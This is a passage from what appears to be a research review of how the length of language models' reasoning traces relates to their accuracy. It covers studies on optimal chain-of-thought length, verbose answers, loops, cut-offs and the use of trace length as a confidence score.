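Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with five to nine layers. They trained these models on sums solved in steps of different sizes, then controlled the length of the trace by placing a special token after the question to set the number of additions per step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96 percent with 5 steps, 95 percent with 6, 94 percent with 8, 89 percent with 12 and 68 percent with 24. Across the wider range of lengths they tested, accuracy rose and then fell as the traces got longer. It peaked at longer traces for longer sums and at shorter traces for models with more layers.

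These models also moved towards the best length under outcome-based reinforcement learning. One began with an equal mix of step sizes on the 24-addition sums and came to favour the five-step solution. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, gave shorter responses on average as its accuracy on programming problems improved. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer under comparable training. The theory allows both results, because a model can start below or above its best length. A change in length during training is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless someone knows the best length in advance.

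Nobody knows how many operations ordinary competition mathematics problems require, so Wu and colleagues generated 60 solutions to each question, using worked examples of varying complexity to encourage different lengths. They counted lines of text as steps and took the length with the highest accuracy as the best. On the hardest level of MATH, the best length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for one with 72 billion. The best length correlated with the share of attempts that failed, with a coefficient of 0.57 for the smallest model and 0.30 to 0.47 for four larger ones.

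These results agree with the theory, but the experiment was much less controlled than the one with sums. The worked examples influenced the length of a solution without fixing it, so a long solution may be the result of an early mistake. Dividing 60 solutions by length also leaves few in some groups, and the group with the highest accuracy will often be ahead partly by luck. This exaggerates the advantage of the "best" length over the longest, which reached 40 percentage points for the largest model. On questions that a model rarely solves, one lucky success can determine the best length. If solutions to those questions are longer overall, the best length will tend to rise with difficulty even when length has no effect on accuracy.

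The inverted U also doesn't appear on every kind of question. In *To Think or Not to Think*, it appeared mainly on questions that the model could solve some of the time, where accuracy peaked close to or slightly below the average length of correct attempts. Accuracy stayed high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest.

### When steps are not equally reliable

In Wu and colleagues' simple model, the twentieth step is as likely to succeed as the first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) question this in *The Deterministic Horizon*, using puzzles in which the solver rearranges a row of items by swapping neighbours and the smallest number of swaps needed is known. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34 percent of those that needed 30. If every step were equally reliable, a success rate of 78 percent over 10 swaps would imply 0.78³, or 47 percent,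 over 30.

Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises with each step. In their fit for GPT-4o, it starts at about 2 percent and rises by roughly 0.1 percentage points per step. Their explanation is that the current state of the puzzle becomes harder to retrieve as the model's text accumulates. A statistical test favoured the rising error rate over a constant one, but it used the number of swaps a puzzle requires as a stand-in for position in the trace. Puzzles that need more swaps may be harder to plan from the beginning, which would produce the same pattern.

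Rising error rates make long traces less reliable than Wu and colleagues' basic formula suggests, but self-correction can offset this because a later step can repair an earlier mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that step accuracy changes over long tasks and that models may correct their own errors. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a task and do not model them separately. Reasoning models do a great deal of both, so the best length for a short sum is a poor guide to how much checking a long proof needs.

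Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best length in another way. They treat each reasoning step as a choice among m options and argue that the chance of a wrong choice is proportional to

m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

D is the number of training examples, and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Suppose a question has 4,096 possible answers and d is 4, so that the error of each choice grows with the square root of m, the number of options. Leaving aside the factor for D, a single choice among all the answers gives an error of 64. Two choices among 64 options each give 2 × √64 = 16, four choices among 8 give 11.3, and twelve choices between 2 give 17. The total error is lowest with four steps because fewer steps make each choice too hard, while more steps add too many errors together.

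The amount of training data multiplies all of these figures by the same factor, so it changes how often the model fails but leaves the best number of steps at four. Two problems can therefore need equally long traces but have very different error rates if one type is much more common in the training data. Nadgir and colleagues likewise argue that the difficult problems are not necessarily those with long traces, and contrast this view with Wu and colleagues'. Familiarity also plays a different role here than in *Performative Thinking?*, where unfamiliar problems disrupted length as well as accuracy.

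### Finite automata and critical length

A problem can be complex because it takes many steps or because there are many possibilities to keep track of at each step. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separate these two kinds of complexity using finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and rules that determine the next state as it reads each symbol. To check whether the string 00110 contains an even number of 1s, it needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and makes five moves, one per digit. The number of moves is called the run length. Adding digits increases only the run length, while a task with more possible values to track needs more states for the same number of moves.

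Lee and colleagues expressed ten tasks in this form, including following a pointer around a list, checking whether brackets match and tracking objects as people swap them. They gave the tasks to 15 models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, without asking for short or long answers, and grouped the responses by length. For every combination of model and task, accuracy peaked at a particular length, which they call the critical length, and both shorter and longer responses were less accurate.

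For the 11 models in the next analysis, the correlation between critical length and run length averaged 0.80 and was at least 0.60 in every model. The correlation between critical length and the number of states averaged only 0.23. Lee and colleagues infer that models use additional tokens mainly to keep track of a changing state, and that the number of possible states has little effect on how many tokens they need. But the correlation with the number of states was −0.88 for one small DeepSeek model and 0.84 for a Qwen model, so the number of states may well matter for particular models.

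The critical length is limited evidence that writing more or less would change the result. Where possible, Lee and colleagues had each model always pick its most probable token, which gives essentially one response per question, so long and short responses mostly answered different questions. Questions with the same run length and number of states should be similarly difficult, but a model may still write more on those that confuse it. An automaton that has reached the right state could remain there indefinitely, and the researchers leave open why accuracy instead falls beyond the critical length.

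Even so, a simple linear formula based on run length and number of states accounted for an average of 65 percent of the variation in critical length. Keeping only responses close to the predicted length raised the models' average accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points, although one model gained nothing. This method requires knowing the automaton behind a question, which is rarely possible outside constructed tasks.

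In Lee and colleagues' data, models trained to reason through reinforcement learning were generally more accurate than ordinary models but had longer critical lengths. This complicates Wu and colleagues' claim that more able models have shorter best traces. Wu and colleagues mostly compared models of different sizes with similar training, so their result may hold among such models but not between ordinary models and reasoning models, which have learned to check and revise their work.

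### How far the results carry over to frontier models

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that larger models also write more when a task requires more steps. It uses a mathematical abstraction of a language model in which only a fixed amount of information about the input can contribute to each new token. For three tasks, it proves that any such system needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The tasks are to decide whether a string of digits contains more 1s than 0s, to decide whether a network of one-way links leads from one point to another, and to find two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of a chosen value.

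They then gave GPT-5.2 these tasks in sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 examples of each size. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input. But on tasks where the theory requires no such growth, such as finding the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2 was accurate without reasoning and its token use did not increase with size.

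The theory also agrees with Lee and colleagues' result on run length, in that the number of dependent steps matters more than the amount of material surrounding them. In a task called pointer chasing, each entry in a table gives the position of the next entry to look up. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of tokens needs to grow only with the number of lookups, even if the table is much larger.

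Models whose token counts grow at a similar rate can still use very different numbers of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the three tasks at the largest size, far more than GPT-5.2, but its accuracy on counting 1s and 0s still fell to about 75 percent. An evaluator can't work out how many operations a task required from an 8,000-token trace without knowing how much that model usually writes per operation.

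Familiarity probably matters in large models too, though its effect on trace length is uncertain. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, and the same puzzles described as abstract graphs. Both versions required the same moves, but as the number of target blocks increased, the model began to fail earlier on the graph version, at around 90 blocks. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the graph version may be a less common way of presenting the problem. In another test, the model again made errors earlier on the graph version, but it also solved some larger problems in that form. Unfamiliar wording made the model less reliable, but the model did not fail almost completely, as the small maze model did.

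The maze experiment therefore shows what can happen in a language model, without establishing that it usually happens in frontier models. Its model learned by imitating one procedure on one kind of maze, while frontier models learn from far more varied material and receive rewards for correct answers. Outsiders also can't see frontier models' training data, so they can't easily test whether an unusually long trace reflects an unfamiliar problem or a hard one.

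The exact values in Wu and colleagues' theory are even harder to apply to other tasks, because C, M and the size of a "step" have clear meanings only in simple tasks such as addition. The trade-off is more general. It requires only that smaller steps are easier and that every additional step carries some risk of an error that the model doesn't later repair. Nobody knows the best length for a real proof or program, so a trace of 20,000 tokens might be far too long for one problem and far too short for another.

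## Are wrong answers longer than right ones?

Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, at least in mathematics. Some of the difference remains when researchers compare several attempts at the same problem, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain all of it. But some models stay fairly accurate even in their longest traces, and the shortest attempts are often not the most reliable.

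### Padding in short factual answers

Before reasoning models became common, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied the relation between length and error on a much smaller scale. They gave 14 language models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible. Four of the five question sets asked for facts from supplied documents, such as research papers or books, and the fifth used exam questions. Any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose. The researchers called this "verbosity compensation" because it resembles how people hesitate when they are unsure.

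In the verbose answers that were not fully correct, the models repeated the question, listed several candidates, answered vaguely, or added unrequested details or formatting. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, a model answered "It is very large". When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes.

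Every model padded some answers on every question set. GPT-4o did so for 29 percent of questions on average, ranging from 15 percent on the exam questions to 50 percent on books and film scripts. The researchers scored answers by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. This measure favours verbose answers because more words give more chances of a match, but verbose answers still scored 12 points lower than concise ones on average. Concise answers scored higher in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. The largest exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verbose answers about books and film scripts scored 9 points higher than its concise ones.

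Longer answers also went with greater uncertainty in the four models tested for it. Based on a few examples, Zhang, Das and Zhang suggest that when a model is uncertain, no informative first word stands out, so it starts with a safe one, such as a word from the question. The answer can't end there, so the model has to keep writing.

The study does not hold the question fixed, so a question whose answer is hard to find could cause both the padding and the error. Its threshold of three tokens also makes it a poor guide to traces of several thousand tokens. In a smaller test in which two models reasoned step by step, recall was 11 to 25 points lower when any step exceeded ten tokens. But a short response with one wordy step counted as verbose, so the test provides little evidence about total length.

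### Pooled comparisons in mathematics

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that shorter responses from reasoning models were much more likely to be right. They tested mostly small open-weight models on six sets of mathematics problems, including MATH and the American competition exam AIME, and repeated each test three or ten times. Errors were especially common in responses above 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong because the models ran out of room, but the trend also held for complete responses well below the limit.

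The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained only to imitate example solutions. That doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because many of the reinforcement-learning models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the pattern was already clear in that model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, and their six problem sets differ in difficulty. R1-Distill-1.5B solved 85 percent of the MATH problems and 22 percent of those from AIME 2025. Difficulty could therefore explain part of the trend.

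*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* reports separate figures for two problem sets, with ten attempts per problem. It compares R1-Distill-1.5B with DeepScaleR, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. The average numbers of tokens were:

| Model | Problems | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Grade-school | 667 | 842 |
| DeepScaleR | Grade-school | 1,375 | 3,069 |
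| R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

This before-and-after comparison is better evidence about reinforcement learning, though it covers only one model. On the grade-school problems, wrong answers were 1.3 times as long as right ones before the additional training and 2.2 times as long after it. On MATH, the ratio rose only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.5.

These averages still mix easy and hard problems, and difficulty affects length. On MATH problems that DeepScaleR and R1-Distill-1.5B both solved every time, DeepScaleR wrote 1,691 tokens on average. On problems that DeepScaleR always solved but R1-Distill-1.5B sometimes failed, DeepScaleR wrote 2,833. Since all of its answers in both groups were right, wrong answers can't account for the extra length.

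Difficulty had a less consistent effect on length for problems that a model never solved. R1-Distill-1.5B wrote less on problems that neither model solved (6,500 tokens) than on problems that only DeepScaleR sometimes solved (7,387). DeepScaleR did the opposite, writing 5,846 tokens on problems that neither model solved and 5,240 on problems that only R1-Distill-1.5B sometimes solved.

### Several attempts at the same problem

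Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, took 150 problems, 30 from each of five mathematics sets, and sampled ten attempts at each from R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B. They discarded the problems that a model always or never solved. For each remaining problem, they compared the average length of the wrong attempts with that of the right ones.

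Wrong attempts averaged 5,541 more tokens than right ones for the smaller model and 5,910 more for the larger one. These differences are large, given that the larger model's responses to AIME problems averaged 11,382 tokens in a separate test.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled 128 attempts per problem from DeepScaleR on AIME 2025 and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC 2023, an easier competition. For both models, longer attempts were less accurate, both across the whole problem set and within individual problems of varying difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, so the pattern doesn't require a model trained to write long traces.

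Wang, Xu and colleagues read attempts of different lengths at the same problem and found that the long ones had typically gone wrong early, for example because the model had chosen the wrong approach or overanalysed the assumptions. To test this, they kept only the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of each wrong attempt and had the model continue from there. For most wrong attempts, continuing from just the first 20 percent made the model substantially less accurate than starting from scratch.

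This supports the view that an early mistake often causes both the wrong answer and the extra length. But the mistake may sometimes come later than it appears, because the researchers recorded the first cut at which accuracy fell below a threshold, and that fall could be a chance dip in a noisy estimate.

#### Where accuracy first rises with length

Comparing the average lengths of right and wrong answers can hide a pattern where accuracy first rises with length and then falls. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* ranks the ten attempts at each problem from shortest to longest and calculates the accuracy at each rank. Each rank contains one attempt at every problem, so the mix of problems is the same throughout.

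R1-Distill-1.5B was most accurate on its second-shortest attempts on MATH and its fourth-shortest on the grade-school problems. DeepScaleR was most accurate on its shortest attempts on MATH and its second-shortest on the grade-school problems. The most accurate attempts were always in the shorter half, but they were the shortest in only one of the four cases.

Marjanović and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. To combine problems with different typical lengths, they rescaled each trace length L as

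x = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest traces for that problem. If these are 4,000 and 24,000 tokens, a trace of 9,000 tokens gets a value of 0.25. The rise and fall also appeared in the average over all problems. This method mostly holds the problem fixed, but a problem with no traces in a given length group can't contribute to that group's average, so the mix of problems can still vary somewhat.

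The same researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 multiplication problems of increasing size, with 40 pairs of numbers for each size and six attempts at each pair. With numbers of up to six digits, the model was right however much it wrote. With numbers of more than twelve digits, it was almost always wrong. Only for numbers of seven to eleven digits did accuracy rise and then fall as the output got longer. This comparison holds the size of the numbers fixed, but not the exact problem.

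Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why very long traces fail. In some, the model starts with a wrong approach and never finds the right one, so the attempt was already failing when it became long. In others, the model finds the correct answer, mistakenly rejects it while checking, and submits a different one, so the additional reasoning caused the error.

### Models whose longest traces are often right

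Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, found large differences between models. They collected three traces for each of 150 MATH problems from DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-7B and two of Alibaba's reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They then sorted each model's 450 traces by length into ten equal groups. The percentages of right answers, from the shortest group (1) to the longest (10), were:

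| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 62 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 51 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 | 84 | 80 | 93 | 80 | 73 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 76 | 69 | 84 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93 percent to 44 percent in the group with the longest traces, and R1-Distill-7B's fell from 91 to 24 percent. QwQ was still right on 73 percent of its longest traces, and Qwen3 was right on 84 percent. Zhai and colleagues describe the relation between length and accuracy as weaker in QwQ and essentially flat in Qwen3.

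In all four models, the longer half of the traces was less accurate than the shorter half: 75 against 87 percent for Qwen3, 71 against 84 for QwQ, 71 against 88 for DeepSeek-R1 and 59 against 84 for R1-Distill-7B. "Flat" therefore overstates how much QwQ and Qwen3 differ from the other two models. They differ mainly in that their accuracy did not collapse among the longest traces. Qwen3's recovery from 69 to 84 percent at the end could be chance, because each group contains only 45 traces.

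#### Long traces as a habit

Zhai and colleagues propose that an unusually long trace is a sign of struggle in DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B, while QwQ and Qwen3 write at length by habit. Their evidence comes from measuring how much of each correct trace the model could have skipped. They cut the trace after successive steps and made the model answer immediately. If a trace has N steps and the model first answers correctly after step k, its redundancy is

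ρ = 1 − k/N

In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps about where the function log x² is defined. The first step was enough for a correct answer, so the redundancy was 1 − 1/86, or 98.8 percent. In another trace, on converting numbers between bases, all 45 steps were necessary and the redundancy was 0.

On the MATH problems, redundancy averaged 91 percent for QwQ and Qwen3, 69 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 61 percent for R1-Distill-7B. QwQ and Qwen3 thus kept writing long after they could have answered. This extra text can make a correct attempt much longer without making the answer more likely to be wrong, which would weaken the link between length and error.

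The measure doesn't show that the partial trace already contained the solution, because a model may be able to work out the answer to an easy problem without writing anything down. When GPT-4o mini had to answer from the same partial Qwen3 traces, average redundancy fell from 91 to 31 percent. Many of the openings that were enough for Qwen3 were evidently not enough for GPT-4o mini. The measure also covers only correct traces, so it can't show what the models were doing in the long traces that failed.

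#### A possible artefact

The limit on output length may explain part of the contrast between models. Zhai and colleagues give a limit of 8,192 tokens, but the longest group of Qwen3 traces averaged 8,898 words. Text normally contains more tokens than words, so the limit apparently did not apply to those traces. It may not have applied to QwQ's traces either, since the longest group averaged 7,074 words.

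The longest groups of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B averaged only 4,525 and 4,727 words, which is consistent with an 8,192-token limit on text full of formulas. If the limit cut off these two models but not the others, some of their longest traces failed because they ran out of tokens, and the models would differ less without the limit.

The comparison also pools different problems. A further calculation for DeepSeek-R1 partly corrects for this by keeping only the traces no longer than the median for their MATH difficulty level, which raised accuracy from 79.8 to 87.6 percent. That implies about 72 percent for the longer half, a gap of roughly 16 points. The gap is 17 points when difficulty level is ignored. The five MATH levels therefore explain very little of the relation between length and accuracy, though problems within a level can still differ considerably in how hard they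 are for a particular model.

### Cut-offs, loops and answers in the wrong format

A tight limit on output can exaggerate how well length predicts errors, because attempts that reach the limit usually count as wrong. It can also understate how much longer wrong attempts are, because it cuts those attempts short.

Cut-offs are a particular concern with *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, which used a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many probably reached the limit. The paper names the limit as a possible reason the longest attempts fail. Cut-offs can't fully explain why wrong answers are longer, since Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same trend among complete responses under a much higher limit.

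Some attempts reach the limit because the model gets stuck in a loop. Yi and colleagues show a trace in which R1-Distill-1.5B eventually writes strings of "Wait" mixed with stray words and punctuation. That trace is very long and illegible, and breakdowns like this could make length and illegibility appear together even if they are otherwise unrelated. Marjanović and colleagues found some evidence that DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces repeat more of their own phrases than its right ones do.

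Loops in some wrong attempts can produce a large average gap. Suppose the right attempts at a problem take 6,000 tokens. Half of the wrong attempts take 7,000, and the other half loop until they reach a limit of 16,000. The wrong attempts then average 11,500 tokens, which is 5,500 more than the right ones and close to the gap that Yi and colleagues measured, but the wrong attempts that didn't loop are only 1,000 tokens longer than the right ones. Loops probably matter less in newer models. In the tests on unsolved mathematics, they occurred in at most 1 percent of the responses from three open-weight models.

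Grading programs can also mark correct solutions wrong. They usually look for the final answer in a particular place or format, and may miss a correct answer written another way. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend graders that accept variations in format and recognise equivalent expressions. Formatting errors can explain why wrong answers are longer only if they are more common in long attempts. If they are more common in short attempts, they make the difference in length look smaller than it is.

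### When the pattern holds

*MolecularIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about the structure of molecules. Each of the ten best-performing models wrote longer responses to questions it failed at every attempt than to those it always got right. This extends the pattern from mathematics to chemistry, but the comparison is between different questions, so difficulty could explain the entire difference in length.

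*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses most clearly in HiToM, the most complex test, and least clearly in ToMBench. The paper concludes that complex tasks trigger this kind of failure, though the tests use different questions and differ in more than complexity. The result still fits the multiplication experiment, where length was uninformative on problems that were easy for the model.

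The type of answer also matters. A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, which more text can't make more complete. In other tasks, the goal is to list as many correct items as possible. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 292 academic texts and asked them to reconstruct each paper's diagram of causes and effects. They scored the diagrams by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of expected items that are listed) and has a maximum of 1.

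Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.535. Its precision for causal links was 0.85 but its recall was only 0.31, so it mostly failed by leaving links out. On a task like this, writing more can improve a score by supplying missing links, and a short answer may deserve more suspicion than a long one. But the added links can also be wrong. Under a stricter scoring method, GPT-5.2 had the highest recall for links but lower precision than most of the other models, which Saklad and colleagues take as a sign that it listed more links overall.

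Longer source texts did not make the task noticeably harder. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.02 higher on the longest quarter of the texts than on the shortest quarter, a negligible difference given how much scores varied. More reasoning about a text helps only if the model uses the results in its final answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned precipitation as a factor in its reasoning trace but left it out of the diagram.

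Length is most useful for spotting errors when a problem has a single answer that the model finds on only some attempts, and when the model normally stops soon after finding it. If the model habitually keeps checking its answer, correct attempts become long too. If the problem is far beyond the model's ability, every attempt fails, so there are no correct attempts to compare. Failed attempts can even become shorter as problems get harder, as they did for several models on unsolved math problems.

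## Using length as a confidence score

Because wrong answers tend to be longer, an evaluator can use length as a rough guide to how far to trust an answer. In tests that pool many problems, length often separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence does. But how well it works depends heavily on the questions, and even when a score ranks answers reasonably well, most of the answers it flags as wrong can still be right.

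### Length and the alternatives

An evaluator can use length as a score by counting the tokens in each trace and ranking shorter traces as more likely to be right. This requires no training, prompt changes or second attempt. It can work even when the trace is hidden, if the developer reports the number of reasoning tokens, as OpenAI does.

Researchers usually compare length with three other kinds of score. The simplest is stated confidence, where they prompt the model to rate its certainty, usually as a percentage. These ratings tend to cluster at certain numbers. The reasoning model Skywork-OR1 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but gave only multiples of five, most often 85 or 95.

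Token entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token. If p is the probability of each possible next token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50 percent, and 0.06 when one has 99 percent and the other 1 percent. Averaging the entropy over the trace gives a score for the whole attempt, but this requires the model's probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't release for reasoning tokens.

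The third kind of score is agreement. The evaluator asks the same question several times and checks how often the answers match. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups. Ten attempts require about ten times as much computation as one, which is a serious drawback when each attempt takes thousands of tokens.

AUROC suits this comparison because it uses only the order of the scores, so a token count doesn't have to be converted to a probability. It also shows when scores are well calibrated on average but don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

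### Length before and after reasoning training

The main evidence for length as a confidence score comes from Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, which they later presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested six reasoning models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, along with the Qwen2.5 models themselves, on ten sets of questions covering medicine, science, trivia and general knowledge. Another language model judged whether each answer was right.

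Length was a weak confidence score before reasoning training and a useful one after it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the AUROCs from this work as 0.56 to 0.60 for the base models and 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models.

As a confidence score, length came within two or three hundredths of stated confidence, on average, in every reasoning model. Combining the two scores helped because they were only loosely correlated. Devic and colleagues rescaled them to the same average and spread, then added them. For the four larger models, the sum did better than either score alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, question set and prompt.

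#### Difficulty and training bias

Devic and colleagues tested whether length predicts errors only because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. They gave one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, 10,000 mathematics problems with difficulty ratings derived from GPT-4o. Length still predicted errors better than chance among problems with the same rating, including those rated hardest.

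This weakens the explanation based on difficulty but doesn't rule it out. Problems with the same rating can still differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of difficulty might track length more closely. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would have been a stricter test.

A known bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, may also contribute to the increase in length's AUROC, but the increase occurs without it too. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. This could teach a model to write longer wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a version that removes the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with ordinary GRPO and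 to 0.591 without the division.

But the increase is small and uneven. With the corrected version, about 70 percent of the increase came from the two sets of questions with free-form answers. On the eight multiple-choice sets, the AUROC rose by only about 0.01 on average. After training, length was still a worse score than the original model's stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.618. The experiment shows that length can become more informative without the bias, but this short training run did not reproduce the much larger difference between the base models and the best reasoning models.

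#### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues favour an explanation based on "forking tokens", which tend to appear where the model's next-token entropy is high, meaning the text could easily have gone another way. In the reasoning models, these tokens include "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". The definition depends on the probabilities rather than the word's meaning, so it doesn't assume that a model writing "maybe" is in doubt.

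In two reasoning models, the number of forking tokens was closely correlated with length, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8 across the question sets. The correlation was weaker in the base model. For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 tokens with the highest entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length and 0.724 for counting just one word. The best word was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets. The researchers picked the best word after seeing which answers were right, so its score is slightly higher than it would be in use.

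These results may mean that traces grow long because the model keeps reaching forking tokens, where it could continue in several ways. That would help explain why length works as a confidence score. But longer traces contain more of almost every common word, so a count of "maybe" could also be an indirect measure of length.

### Open-ended mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi challenged the idea that length becomes informative because of reasoning training. The study covers eight open-weight models and 1,171 problems, with eight attempts by each model at each problem, or 74,944 attempts in all. Two of the eight are Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on, and two more are the same Qwen3 models with it off. Two Olmo-3-Think models always reason, and two Gemma-3 models had no reasoning training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the AUROCs of length were:

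| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Never trained for it | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | On | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Never trained for it | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | On | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 |

The four models that reasoned had an average AUROC of 0.872, and the four that didn't averaged 0.878. However, two of those last four were Qwen3 models that had reasoning training but had reasoning turned off. The Gemma models, which had no reasoning training, are the better test. They averaged 0.911, so length can be a strong confidence score without that training. Turning reasoning on raised each Qwen3 model's AUROC by 0.03 or less.

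Althoubi attributes the disagreement with Devic and colleagues to the format of the answers. On this account, length varies widely with difficulty on open-ended mathematics problems but varies little on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice sets. The multiple-choice range includes the whole range that Devic and colleagues reported for their reasoning models.

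Format probably isn't the whole explanation. The open-ended problems in the study are all competition mathematics, while the multiple-choice questions cover science and other academic subjects, so the effects of format and subject are hard to separate. In Devic and colleagues' results, OpenThinker2's scores for the two formats overlap, with 0.810 and 0.746 on the two free-form sets and between 0.616 and 0.795 on the multiple-choice sets. The range of difficulty within a set may matter more than answer format.

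These AUROCs pool different problems, so even a figure of 0.9 is little help in choosing between two attempts at the same one.

#### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any score can do, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates this limit for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. If a is the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, the share of questions it knows is

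K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

A perfect score would always rank known answers above wrong ones, but would rank a lucky guess above a wrong one only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6 percent of its usable answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. With c = 0.25, K is 0.18, so more than half of its right answers would be lucky guesses and no confidence score could exceed about 0.73. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set with ten options, the limit was at least 0.98 for all eight models. Guessing can therefore explain some of the weak results on GPQA-Diamond but hardly any of those on MMLU-Pro.

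#### Moving to new questions

Length also lost the most AUROC of the four scores when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four question sets. Its AUROC fell in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. This was the largest fall of any score in six models and within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. The AUROC of agreement fell in seven models, while that of the probability the model assigned to its own text rose in most models.

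The drop partly reflects the difference between formats, since 498 of the 671 problems in the other four sets are multiple-choice. On AMC, a set of competition problems outside MATH-500, length scored 0.965, higher than any model's result on MATH-500. Length can therefore work well on new problems of a similar kind.

A fixed length cut-off is harder to reuse than a ranking by length. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,300 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,100 on AIME, so a limit of 10,000 tokens could pick out unusual traces on MATH-500 but would flag a trace of average length on AIME. Gemma-3-12B averaged only 860 tokens on MATH-500. An evaluator needs to know what length is normal for both the model and the kind of problem before calling a trace long.

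### Graders biased by length

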